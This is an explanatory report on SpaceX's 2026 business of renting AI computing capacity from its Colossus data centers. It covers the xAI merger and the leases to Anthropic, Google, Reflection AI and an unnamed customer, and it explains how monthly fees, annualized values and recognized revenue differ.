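# SpaceX's $13.3 billion-a-year AI computing contract with an unnamed customer (September 2026)

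## What the contract is, and how renting out AI computing works

In September 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, disclosed a contract to supply computing capacity for artificial intelligence (AI) for $1.11 billion a month, or about $13.3 billion a year, starting on 1 December. Its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, announced the deal on 10 September at a Goldman Sachs conference, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026). He did not name the customer. SpaceX had signed similar contracts earlier in the year with Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google, and the startup Reflection AI.

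### How a rocket company came to own AI data centers

SpaceX got its AI data centers by merging with xAI, a company Musk founded in 2023 to develop Grok, a chatbot and the family of language models behind it. Such models need enormous amounts of computation, first for training (fitting the model to data) and then for inference (producing answers for users), and xAI built its own data centers for both. The fullest description of them is in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). An S-1 is the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. SpaceX filed this version on 1 June 2026, shortly before its stock market listing.

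The first site, Colossus 1, occupies a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI got the first cluster of machines there running in 2024, after 122 days of work. Colossus 2 is spread over Memphis and neighboring Southaven, Mississippi, and its first cluster took 91 days. SpaceX compares these times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt data center. This comparison favors SpaceX a little because the benchmark is for a complete site on empty land, while the 122 days cover only the first cluster, in an existing building. Still, xAI was unusually fast, partly because it generated almost all of the electricity on site. By spring 2026, the two sites together provided about one gigawatt of computing power.

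Musk announced SpaceX's purchase of xAI on Monday 2 February 2026, and SpaceX says the merger took effect the same day. Accounts that say January probably do so because Reuters first reported the deal the week before, as noted in its *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal as Musk looks to unify AI* (2026). The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Gerut's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (2026) gives the same total. Investors in xAI received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each share they held. At the expected price of about $527 per SpaceX share, reported in KSL's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal as Musk looks to unify AI*, an xAI share was worth roughly $75.50.

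No outside market set these prices, because both companies were still private. Musk was chief executive of both, and SpaceX's accountants treat the merger as a transaction between entities under common control. The last valuations before the deal, which KSL also reported, were $800 billion for SpaceX and $230 billion for xAI. The merger valued SpaceX 25% higher and xAI about 9% higher. It is safest to read the $1.25 trillion as the exchange rate between two groups of shareholders. SpaceX had no public price until it listed its shares in June.

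Common control also affects how to read SpaceX's accounts. SpaceX restated its results for earlier years to include xAI, so the figures for 2025 cover a business that it did not yet own. SpaceX reported them by segment:

| Segment, 2025 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity (mainly Starlink satellite internet) | $11.4 billion | $4.4 billion profit |
| Space (launches and spacecraft) | $4.1 billion | $0.7 billion loss |
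| AI (the former xAI) | $3.2 billion | $6.4 billion loss |
| Whole company | $18.7 billion | $2.6 billion loss |

The AI segment's $3.2 billion came from advertising on the social network X, which xAI had bought in March 2025, and from subscriptions, data licences and paid access to Grok. SpaceX did not list rent from outside users of the data centers as a source of income. The segment's loss was larger than Starlink's profit, and much of it came from hardware costs. The segment's research and development costs rose from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $5.1 billion in 2025. The largest part of the increase was depreciation of AI chips, the share of their purchase price that the owner books as a cost each year. Capital spending on the segment was $12.7 billion in 2025, about three fifths of the company's total.

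SpaceX bears the depreciation on its chips whether they are busy or idle, which is the simplest reason for it to rent them out. The $13.3 billion a year from this one customer is about four times the entire AI segment's revenue in 2025.

### What the customer pays for

"Hosting deal" and "cloud services agreement" are two names for the same arrangement. SpaceX runs machines that it owns or leases, and the customer pays a monthly fee to use them over an internet or private connection. The industry calls this product "compute", meaning processors together with the networking, storage and power systems that keep them working.

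Most of the value is in the GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed them to draw images, but they also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. The GPUs in SpaceX's data centers come from Nvidia. Training a large model requires many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links between them leave expensive processors idle. The customer therefore rents a cluster of connected GPUs rather than individual ones. In Anthropic's case, SpaceX also supplies ordinary processors, storage and high-speed networking.

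The fee has to cover more than chips. SpaceX's costs of running its data centers include building rent, maintenance, energy, bandwidth, wages for operations staff, and the depreciation of servers and network equipment. The fee also has to cover cooling, because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. The customer brings its own software, models and data. Under its contract with SpaceX, Anthropic keeps ownership of all of these, which is important because SpaceX trains a competing model.

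Three numbers commonly describe the size of such a contract, and none is enough alone. The first is the number of GPUs. According to *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Anthropic's contract covers roughly 325,000 GPUs for $1.25 billion a month and Google's covers about 110,000 for $920 million, so Google pays more than twice as much per GPU. Part of such a gap can come from the hardware, because old and new chips each count as one GPU even though a new chip does far more work than one from a few years earlier.

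The second measure is electrical power, the rate at which a site draws or supplies energy. It is given in megawatts (one million watts) or gigawatts (a thousand megawatts). Operators rate data centers this way because the available power limits how many chips a building can run. Cooling and other equipment also use electricity, and engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness, the power of the whole facility divided by the power of its computing equipment. At a ratio of 1.2, a cluster that draws 30 megawatts needs 36 megawatts at the site boundary, and either number may appear in a press release.

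The third measure is the monthly fee, which is the natural place to start for the September contract because Johnsen gave it directly. Converting a fee into chips or megawatts requires assuming a price for each.

### Why an AI company rents

Demand for AI computing exceeds supply, and a new data center takes years to build, so a developer that starts building today can't use it to train this year's model. Sean Cray, an analyst at the credit rating company Moody's, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this allows SpaceX to charge a premium to customers who need capacity immediately. Renting also spares the customer the purchase price of the chips and the risk that they become outdated. But the customer pays the provider's profit margin throughout the contract and owns none of the equipment at the end.

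Companies that mainly rent out AI computing capacity are called neoclouds. SpaceX signs the same kind of contract, but it built Colossus for its own models and still trains Grok there. It told investors that leasing lets it earn money from part of its capacity while keeping the option to take that capacity back for its own projects. Neoclouds have no such competing use for their machines, so a SpaceX customer has to consider whether SpaceX will eventually need the capacity for Grok, as well as whether the price will stay attractive.

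### Four figures that look alike

News reports about these contracts use four different sums of money, often without labeling them. An invented example is the easiest way to tell them apart.

Suppose a developer rents 20,000 GPUs for 36 months, starting on 1 January, at a full fee of $100 million a month. That is $5,000 per GPU per month, or a little under $7 an hour. The landlord cannot switch on all the machines at once, so the contract starts with a two-month ramp, during which capacity arrives in stages and the developer pays half the fee. After the first six months, either side can end the contract by giving 90 days' notice. For simplicity, the landlord books each month's fee as that month's revenue.

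| Figure | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | Full rate, after the ramp | $100 million |
| Annualized value | $100 million × 12 | $1.2 billion |
| Maximum contract total | 2 × $50 million + 34 × $100 million | $3.5 billion |
| Recognized revenue, first quarter | $50 million + $50 million + $100 million | $200 million |
| Recognized revenue, first year | 2 × $50 million + 10 × $100 million | $1.1 billion |

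If the developer finds cheaper machines elsewhere and gives notice on 1 July, the first day it can, the contract ends around the end of September. By then the landlord has collected two months at $50 million and seven at $100 million. The total of $800 million is less than a quarter of the maximum and two thirds of the annualized value. It is also all the landlord could count on at signing, assuming it delivered the machines on time. The landlord can give notice too, which would leave the developer about three months to move its work to another data center in a market where capacity is scarce.

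SpaceX's contracts have the same parts. Anthropic's had a ramp in May and June 2026 and has a 90-day exit. The September contract has a monthly fee of $1.11 billion, and the $13.3 billion is that fee times twelve. This annualized value is a rate, so it would be the same whether the contract ran for three years or ended after seven months. Because the contract starts on 1 December, it can add at most one month's fee, about $1.1 billion, to SpaceX's 2026 revenue.

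The same caution applies to the total for all the customers. The News International listed monthly fees of $1.25 billion from Anthropic, $920 million from Google and $150 million from Reflection AI. With the new contract, the fees come to $3.43 billion a month, or about $41.1 billion a year. SpaceX's leasing business had not yet reached that annual revenue in mid-September, although ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI заполучила загадочного заказчика, который будет приносить ей $13,3 млрд в год* (2026), a Russian trade report, said it had. Google's payments were due to begin in October and the unnamed customer's in December, so customers were not yet paying the full fee on contracts that made up more than half of the total.

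Quiroz-Gutierrez said in July that the Anthropic and Google contracts could together bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's entire 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. The arithmetic is right, but it compares an annualized value with revenue that SpaceX had already earned.

Headlines often report the maximum value of a contract. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) does this, since Google's fee of $920 million a month comes to $30.4 billion over the 33 months from October 2026 to June 2029. That total assumes that neither side leaves early and that SpaceX delivers on schedule. Google could terminate the contract if SpaceX failed to provide access to the chips by 30 September.

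Recognized revenue is the figure recorded in the accounts, and it lags far behind the other figures. For the second quarter of 2026 (April to June), SpaceX (2026) announced $14.1 billion of "contracted sales" from its new cloud services agreements. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that those agreements brought in $1.6 billion of revenue that quarter, out of $2.56 billion for the whole AI segment.

The $14.1 billion cannot be the sum of the contracts' maximum values, because Google signed in that quarter and its contract alone could run to $30 billion. The 90-day exit may explain the lower figure. If SpaceX counted only the months in which its customers could not cancel, several years of fees would shrink to about $14.1 billion.

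## Spring 2026: the first large lease, to Anthropic

In May 2026, Anthropic became the first company to lease a large amount of computing capacity from SpaceX. SpaceX had agreed a month earlier to supply GPUs to Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, but that deal was more like a step toward a takeover than a lease. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Cursor would help to improve Grok, and SpaceX could buy the company for $60 billion in shares. If SpaceX gave up the option, it would owe Cursor $10 billion in fees. Anthropic, one of Grok's strongest competitors, was simply renting capacity.

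### How the contract grew

Ami Vora, Anthropic's head of product, announced the deal on 6 May at the company's developer conference in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic said it would use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, which would give it more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month. SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit, also announced the deal in *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), which lists H100, H200 and newer GB200 chips at the site. Neither company gave a price or a duration.

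The deal soon expanded beyond Colossus 1. Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, wrote on X that Anthropic would also add GB200 capacity at Colossus 2 throughout June, as reported in The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. SpaceX disclosed the price when it published its prospectus on 20 May. The passage, which the software developer Willison (2026) copied out that day, includes the fee, the end date and the names of both sites, but not the number of chips. SpaceX added that number in its amendment of 1 June.

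| Date (2026) | Sites | GPUs | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May, joint announcement | Colossus 1 | Over 220,000 | Not disclosed |
| 20 May, first public prospectus | Colossus 1 and 2 | Not disclosed | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, reduced in May and June 2026 |
| 1 June, amended prospectus | Colossus 1 and 2 | About 325,000 | Unchanged |

If Colossus 1 supplied a little over 220,000 of the 325,000 GPUs, then roughly 100,000, or just under a third, were at Colossus 2. Their share of the computing power was probably larger, because most of the chips at Colossus 1 are older.

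At the full rate, Anthropic pays $15 billion a year. The total is less certain because SpaceX did not disclose the reduced fee for the first two months, May and June 2026. The 35 months at the full rate, from July 2026 through May 2029, come to $43.75 billion. The first two months add at most two full fees, or $2.5 billion, so the total is between $43.75 billion and $46.25 billion. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, by the market newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), gives the same range. If Anthropic paid half the fee in both months, the total would be $45 billion.

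Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) fits this range. The Information put the total at about $40 billion. That is less than the 35 full payments alone, so it is either a loose rounding or a mistake. All of these totals assume no early exit and are based on the June contract, before the companies enlarged it in the autumn.

In early May, Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, expected the deal to bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year, including more than $2.5 billion in cash profit, Fortune reported. The actual fee was about four to five times as high. Adding Colossus 2 explains some of the difference, but it raised the number of GPUs by only about half, so most of the gap must come from how much Anthropic was willing to pay for each chip.

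### Why SpaceX had chips to rent

On the day of the announcement, Musk wrote on X that he was comfortable leasing out Colossus 1 because SpaceX's AI unit had already moved its training to Colossus 2 (quoted in Ji, *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*). SpaceX's prospectus also places the training of Grok-5, the next large Grok model, at Colossus 2. But a developer that moves its training to a new site would normally want to keep the old one too, and Musk did not say why SpaceX could spare over 220,000 GPUs.

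Five weeks later, Bloomberg's *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026) gave a less flattering account. SpaceX had reportedly planned to train its most advanced models on three data center campuses working as one. Anonymous sources familiar with the matter said the plan ran into trouble at Colossus 1 because the other two campuses were more than ten miles away and the links to them were too slow. Aging network equipment and the site's mixture of chips made this worse. According to the report, SpaceX then decided that Colossus 1 would be worth more to outside customers. The company did not respond to a request for comment.

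The reported faults make technical sense. When many GPUs train one model, each usually works on its own share of the data, and then they all combine their results before the next step. Each step therefore takes as long as the slowest chip, plus the time to combine results. If an old chip needs two seconds for the same amount of work that a new chip finishes in one, the new chip sits idle half the time. Engineers can give the old chips less work, but then they have to balance the load across every kind of chip in the cluster.

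Colossus 1 had this problem on a large scale. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted roughly 200,000 H100 and H200 chips there, from Nvidia's older Hopper generation, and about 30,000 GB200s, from the newer Blackwell generation. Ludlow's sources said the other campuses used Blackwell chips more uniformly, so connecting Colossus 1 to them would have forced fast chips to wait for slow ones.

The distance was probably a smaller obstacle than the capacity of the links. A signal crosses ten miles of optical fiber in less than a tenth of a millisecond, while one step in training a large model can take seconds. The delay comes from moving enormous amounts of data over links with too little capacity. SemiAnalysis described Google as the master of training across several data centers, so the method can work for a company whose network is built for it.

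Colossus 1 may still have been useful for training. SemiAnalysis had called it the largest fully operational cluster working as a single machine, outside Google, and Musk's remark that training had "moved" implies that xAI once trained there. The problem Ludlow reported came from connecting the site to others. Constantin (2026) writes in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX had no surplus and could not make the facility work for its own models, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

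SpaceX's own wording suggests it had spare computing capacity. In its 20 May prospectus, it described the Anthropic deal as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity", as The Deep Dive noted. In the 1 June amendment, SpaceX changed this to "a portion of the compute capacity" without giving a reason. Ludlow also wrote that SpaceX was not fully using the infrastructure, and Tom's Hardware mentioned reports that Colossus 1 had more capacity than Grok's users needed.

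The accounts are compatible. Musk described where the training went, and Ludlow's sources explained why SpaceX did not combine the old site with the new ones. SpaceX could still have used Colossus 1 to answer Grok users' questions, since inference does not require the sites to work in step, but Grok apparently had too few users to fill it. According to SpaceX, about 117 million people used Grok's features in March 2026, up from 89 million in December. Demand was growing quickly, so the surplus might not have lasted.

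Another, weaker clue is that on the night before the announcement, xAI told developers it would shut off Grok 4.1 Fast and several other models on 15 May, only ten days later. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) wondered whether xAI had been running those models at Colossus 1. That would fit with xAI clearing the data center for Anthropic, but nobody has confirmed it.

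### The 11% figure

The Information reported that xAI's "model FLOPs utilization" had been around 11% in recent weeks, according to a person who saw the figure in an internal memo. FLOPs are floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic of a neural network. The measure divides the arithmetic that a model strictly requires by the most that the chips could perform in the same time. A GPU that is running but spends most of its time waiting for data from other chips therefore has low utilization. Many articles wrongly report the figure as the share of xAI's GPUs in use, including Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*.

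No company comes near 100%. A researcher at a rival developer told The Information that most of xAI's competitors struggled to get past 40%, but called 11% appallingly low. The 11% figure rests on one anonymous person. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* provides better evidence that xAI's performance was poor. It quotes a memo by Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX executive who had taken charge of xAI. Nicolls called the training performance of xAI's computers "embarrassingly low", said the company was "clearly behind" its competitors, and planned a significant improvement within two months. Business Insider did not give a percentage.

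An inefficient developer needs more chips for the same job, so poor efficiency does not by itself leave chips free to rent. The Information put xAI's fleet at about 500,000 GPUs. If all of them worked at 11% efficiency, they would accomplish as much as 137,500 similar chips at 40%. By fixing its software, xAI could in principle have done the same training with little more than a quarter of its GPUs, but there is no sign that it had done so by May. The low efficiency matters more for the price, because a GPU that does little useful work for its owner can be worth much more to a tenant who uses it well, which leaves room for a rent that suits both.

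### What Colossus 1 does not explain

The technical problems can't be the whole reason for the deal, because Anthropic also got part of Colossus 2. That site had the newer and more uniform chips, and SpaceX was training Grok-5 there. In June, Wccftech asked why SpaceX would rent out Colossus 2 if Grok needed the machines to stay competitive. Anthropic's 325,000 GPUs were nearly two thirds of SpaceX's fleet by number, based on The Information's figure of 500,000. The share was probably lower by June, since SpaceX was still installing chips, but it was still large.

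Money is the most likely explanation. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI segment had revenue of $818 million, an operating loss of about $2.5 billion, and capital spending of $7.7 billion. Anthropic's full fee for three months is $3.75 billion, more than four times the segment's revenue that quarter. SpaceX was also about to sell around $75 billion of shares to the public, and Ludlow noted that it made its data centers a key part of its pitch to investors. A contract with a leading AI company let SpaceX show investors that others would pay to use those data centers.

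Ji reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, called the deal "a blow to the idea that Grok will remain a frontier ...". Mollick argued that a company trying to stay at the frontier does not give up computing capacity. SpaceX disputed this, telling investors that it had enough capacity for its own training and inference as well as for Anthropic, and Johnsen said that the company had not given up on Grok. SpaceX has not published the figures that would settle the matter, such as how many GPUs it kept for Grok and how heavily it used them.

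### Why Anthropic rented from a competitor

Anthropic needed more capacity immediately because its servers could not keep up with demand. Its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. According to Ji, its main services had recently been available about 99.1% of the time, equivalent to nearly 80 hours of downtime a year. Anthropic capped how much each subscriber could use in any five hours, with tighter limits at peak times. Axios reported that developers were hitting these caps and that Anthropic was moving toward charging by usage.

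On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for Claude Code, its programming tool, on most paid plans. It also stopped lowering individual subscribers' Claude Code limits at peak times and let outside developers send more requests to Opus, its line of large models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on stage that the deal was meant to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). The new limits took effect before Anthropic expected to have all of Colossus 1, and Anthropic also attributed them to its other recent computing deals.

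Anthropic's other deals were larger, but most of their capacity would come later. Amazon had agreed to supply up to 5 gigawatts, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026. Google and the chip company Broadcom would start supplying another 5 gigawatts in 2027. Anthropic also had a $30 billion arrangement for Microsoft's cloud and a $50 billion construction plan with the data center company Fluidstack. The Colossus 1 lease covered only 300 megawatts, but the machines were already running, and Anthropic could have them within weeks.

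The site also suited Anthropic's purpose better than it had suited SpaceX's. Brown said the new capacity would go mainly to inference. To answer users, a company runs many separate copies of a model, each on a relatively small group of chips, and the copies do not have to wait for one another. Old and new GPUs can therefore work side by side, and slow links to a campus ten miles away hardly matter. Anthropic was also used to mixed hardware, since it already ran Claude on chips designed by Amazon, Google and Nvidia.

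The price was high even for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Verdict reported that Anthropic had told investors its revenue for April to June could exceed $10.9 billion and that it expected its first operating profit, of $559 million. SpaceX's full fee for three months equals about a third of that revenue and nearly seven times that profit. Most of the money goes to a competitor. The $15 billion a year is more than SpaceX spent building up its AI segment in all of 2025, so Anthropic is in effect helping to pay for the machines that train Grok. Refusing the deal would have left Anthropic's customers short of capacity, and another developer might have taken the chips.

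The deal also drew criticism over pollution at the site. According to Willison, Colossus 1 at first ran on gas turbines without federal air pollution permits or pollution controls, which xAI avoided by classing the turbines as temporary. He added that credible reports linked the site to a rise in hospital admissions. Andy Masley, a writer who usually defends data centers against environmental criticism, said he would not run his computing there. Willison accepted that Anthropic was severely short of capacity but thought the deal looked very bad at a time when data centers had become a heated political issue.

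### Musk's change of mind

In February 2026 Musk had called Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic" on X and written that it hated Western civilization. Roytburg (2026) contrasted these posts with the new contract in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, published the day after the contract was announced. Musk explained that he had since spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they tried to make Claude good for humanity, and that nobody had set off his "evil detector".

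Musk also compared the lease to SpaceX's rocket business, which launches satellites for competitors on fair terms. The comparison is reasonable, and it describes SpaceX's commercial interest better than a change in Musk's opinion of Anthropic does. He may well have changed his opinion, but SpaceX had strong reasons to sign regardless. By early May, it had a large site that did not fit its training plans, an AI business losing billions of dollars, and a share sale about five weeks away.

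In its announcement, Anthropic wrote about capacity and usage limits and did not mention the attacks. It also said it was interested in working with SpaceX on several gigawatts of computing in orbit. SpaceX repeated this in its own announcement, though neither company described the interest as an order. The idea was useful to SpaceX because it was asking investors to believe in satellite data centers, which it hoped to begin launching as early as 2028.

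Musk wrote publicly that SpaceX could take the computers back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison assumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic. SpaceX did not list this condition among the terms in its prospectus, although the right to leave on 90 days' notice could serve the same purpose. Musk has also said, in a remark quoted by Ludlow, that SpaceX might need the chips back for its own use if computing capacity became "super tight".

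## June to August 2026: Google, Reflection AI and the decision to make leasing a business

SpaceX told investors in the 3 June 2026 version of its prospectus that it expected to sign more contracts like the one with Anthropic. Two days later it signed one with Google. A much smaller contract with the startup Reflection AI became public on 22 June, ten days after SpaceX's shares began trading.

### The Google contract

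Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for the use of about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, plus CPUs, memory and related components. SpaceX would bring the machines online in stages through September, and Google would pay a reduced fee until then. Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026) quotes these terms from SpaceX's filing. The full monthly payments total $30.4 billion, and the contract's maximum is somewhat higher because it includes the reduced fee, which SpaceX did not disclose.

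SpaceX had until 30 September to provide access to all the GPUs, plus a grace period of one month. If it was late after that, Google could cancel the contract, or keep the GPUs already provided and pay proportionally less, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). For example, with 88,000 GPUs, or 80% of the order, Google's fee would be $736 million a month.

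This deadline should be 30 September 2026, and the date after which either side can leave on 90 days' notice should be 31 December 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs $920M monthly compute deal with SpaceX* puts both in 2027. But the newsletter robonomics, in *SpaceX*, quotes the filing as saying "After December 31, 2026", and Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (2026) gives 2026 for both dates. The payment schedule also rules out 2027 for the September deadline, because Google owes the full fee from October 2026, so the ramp at a reduced fee has to end the month before.

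*Google will pay SpaceX $920M per month for compute* (2026) noted that SpaceX did not say which data center Google would use. Anthropic had already taken all of Colossus 1, so Google's GPUs had to be at Colossus 2 or in new buildings. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that the GPUs would need about a fifth of a gigawatt of power and several billion dollars of spending, most of it before Google paid its first full fee. The schedule was also tight, since SpaceX's record for bringing a first cluster online was 91 days, which would end in early September if counted from the signing.

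SpaceX was adding capacity fast enough to cover Google's estimated needs. SiliconANGLE reported that SpaceX's total capacity grew from about 1 gigawatt in the spring to 1.4 gigawatts by its August results. That increase is about twice what Cape Fear Advisors thought Google needed, but SpaceX did not say how much of it was for Google.

Google agreed to pay a high price, about $11.50 per GPU per hour by robonomics' calculation. CoreWeave, a large neocloud, listed GB200 machines at about $10.50 per GPU per hour on demand. On-demand customers can stop whenever they like and usually pay more than those who sign for several years, yet Google's contract runs to 2029. The 90-day exit may explain part of the difference, because it makes the contract more like a short rental. Google may also have received newer chips than GB200s, and few companies could offer 110,000 GPUs within four months.

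### Why Google rented, and what it owns of SpaceX

Google is a surprising tenant because it has its own data centers and designs its own AI chips. Its cloud division told Bloomberg that the deal was "a short-term, timely agreement to ensure we have bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for AI agents, where demand had been even higher than the company expected. Arroyo and Love report in *SpaceX inks US$30 bil computing power deal with Google* that Google Cloud's backlog, the work customers have contracted for but that the company has not yet recorded as revenue, had nearly doubled in one quarter to more than $460 billion. That gave Google an obvious reason to rent. Thirty-three months is long for a short-term agreement, but the exit clause lets Google leave once its own data centers catch up.

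Google is also a SpaceX shareholder. It held 6.11% of the company at the end of 2025, and Arroyo and Love estimate its stake at roughly 5% after the merger with xAI. This is consistent with the merger terms, which gave xAI's investors a fifth of the combined company. Every existing SpaceX holding therefore shrank by a fifth, which left Google with 4.9%.

The stake gave Google a financial interest in how the stock market valued SpaceX. At the price SpaceX set for its shares in June, 5% of the company was worth about $89 billion. A 1% rise in SpaceX's value would therefore be worth nearly $900 million to Google, about as much as one month's fee. That interest may make the contract weaker evidence of outside demand, but Google's backlog alone is enough to explain the deal.

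### The June listing

SpaceX priced its initial public offering on 11 June at $135 a share. The sale of 555,555,555 shares raised $75 billion, and trading on the Nasdaq was to start the next day, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). SpaceX later announced that the banks handling the sale had used their full option to buy another 83,333,333 shares, which brought the total to $86.25 billion. The offer price valued the company at $1.78 trillion, and the shares closed their second day of trading at $192.50, according to the financial data company PitchBook (2026).

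SpaceX disclosed both of its big leases in the weeks before this share sale. It published Anthropic's fee on 20 May and announced the Google contract one week before trading began. The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute* mentioned that timing near the top. The disclosure itself is not odd, because a company that sells shares to the public can be sued for leaving out important facts, and a contract worth up to $30 billion is clearly important. But SpaceX and Google had some choice about when to sign, and signing before the listing was worth more to SpaceX because investors could then count two leading AI companies as customers, even though Google's first full payment was almost four months away.

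Some investors may have overestimated SpaceX's revenue from leasing. PitchBook forecast that the company's AI infrastructure would bring in $16.3 billion in 2026, thanks to the Anthropic and Google contracts. At the full rates, Anthropic would pay $7.5 billion from July to December and Google $2.76 billion from October to December, a total of $10.26 billion. The other $6 billion would have to come from the ramp months, which would add only about $6.2 billion even at full rates, and the customers pay less in those months. On the contracts known in June, the forecast was too high unless it included other income, such as Grok subscriptions.

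### Reflection AI

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, two former researchers at Google's AI lab DeepMind, founded Reflection AI to build open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks Multibillion-Dollar Computing Deal With Reflection* (2026) reported that Reflection said on 22 June it would pay SpaceX $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029. Reflection would use GB300 chips, a newer version of the GB200, at Colossus 2. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) says the contract has a ramp-up period and a 90-day exit, like the others.

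The 42 monthly payments from July 2026 to December 2029 total $6.3 billion, which matches the total in Quartz (2026). *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal* (Curry, 2026) says the contract ends in May 2029, but that would make 35 payments and only $5.25 billion, so the date must be a mistake.

The companies did not disclose the number of GPUs. At the price Google pays per GPU, $150 million a month would rent about 18,000. Robonomics estimated the capacity at 140 to 250 megawatts, but it seems to have divided the $6.3 billion total by one year's revenue per gigawatt. Dividing the annual fee of $1.8 billion instead gives about 40 to 70 megawatts.

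Reflection is a riskier customer than Google. In June it was still training its models and depended on investors, including Nvidia. Axios noted that Nvidia had put $800 million into Reflection, which was now paying to use Nvidia chips that SpaceX had bought. That investment would cover a little more than five months of Reflection's payments to SpaceX. SpaceX shares were down 10% on the day of the announcement, according to Asianet Newsable, though the deal may not have been the reason.

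With Reflection, SpaceX's leases reached an annualized value of $27.8 billion:

| Customer | Monthly fee | Annualized value | Full fee starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.25 billion | $15.00 billion | July 2026 |
| Google | $0.92 billion | $11.04 billion | October 2026 |
| Reflection AI | $0.15 billion | $1.80 billion | July 2026 |
| Total | $2.32 billion | $27.84 billion | |

Until October, only Anthropic and Reflection owed their full fees, which came to $1.4 billion a month, a rate of $16.8 billion a year. Google owed a reduced fee of unknown size. Curry reported $25.3 billion of "contracted revenue" from the three deals, which matches neither their annualized value nor their maximum total of more than $80 billion.

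### How Colossus 2 became a rental property

In early May, Musk had rejected suggestions that low use of Grok had left SpaceX with a lot of spare capacity. He said that Colossus 2 would serve only Grok and SpaceX's other AI products, according to Curry. But in the prospectus passage that Willison quoted on 20 May, Anthropic also got capacity there.

In a post that Willison quoted in May, Musk left room for more customers, writing that SpaceX would provide computing capacity to "AI companies" that took the right steps to make AI good for humanity. But on 28 May he wrote that SpaceX "has not committed to leasing Colossus for years" and that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short commitment, Cape Fear Advisors reported. Eight days later SpaceX signed with Google. By then, robonomics estimated, Anthropic and Google were renting about 205,000 of the 550,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, or 37%.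 The Reflection contract was the first for which the customer named Colossus 2 as the only site.

In the June prospectus, SpaceX described a "dual monetization strategy" of earning a return on the same machines both by renting out capacity and by using it for its own AI products. It also kept the option of taking back the capacity it rented out.

This describes the Anthropic lease well, at least for Colossus 1, but it fits the Google contract less well. SpaceX probably had to buy and install many of the 110,000 GPUs for Google over the summer to meet the contract's deadline. Leasing had become a business of its own rather than a way to use spare chips.

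### Did leasing give up ground in the race to build models?

The answer depends largely on how many GPUs SpaceX kept for Grok, and estimates of its fleet vary widely. Anthropic and Google together rented about 435,000 GPUs. That would be 87% of the fleet by The Information's spring estimate of 500,000, though SpaceX was still adding chips. Robonomics' figures of 230,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and 550,000 at Colossus 2 give a share of 56%. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026), an article from the news outlet Puck, puts the two sites at well above a million GPUs, which would make the share less than 44%.

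Electrical power is a better guide because SpaceX publishes its total. Robonomics put Anthropic's share at about 590 megawatts. Adding 200 megawatts for Google and 40 to 70 for Reflection gives around 850 megawatts, or about 60% of the 1.4 gigawatts SpaceX had by August. If these rough estimates are right, Grok was left with about 550 megawatts, more than the 400 megawatts the company had for everything a year earlier, so leasing slowed Grok's growth but didn't stop it. It is less clear whether that was enough to keep up with Anthropic and Google, which were also adding capacity from many other suppliers.

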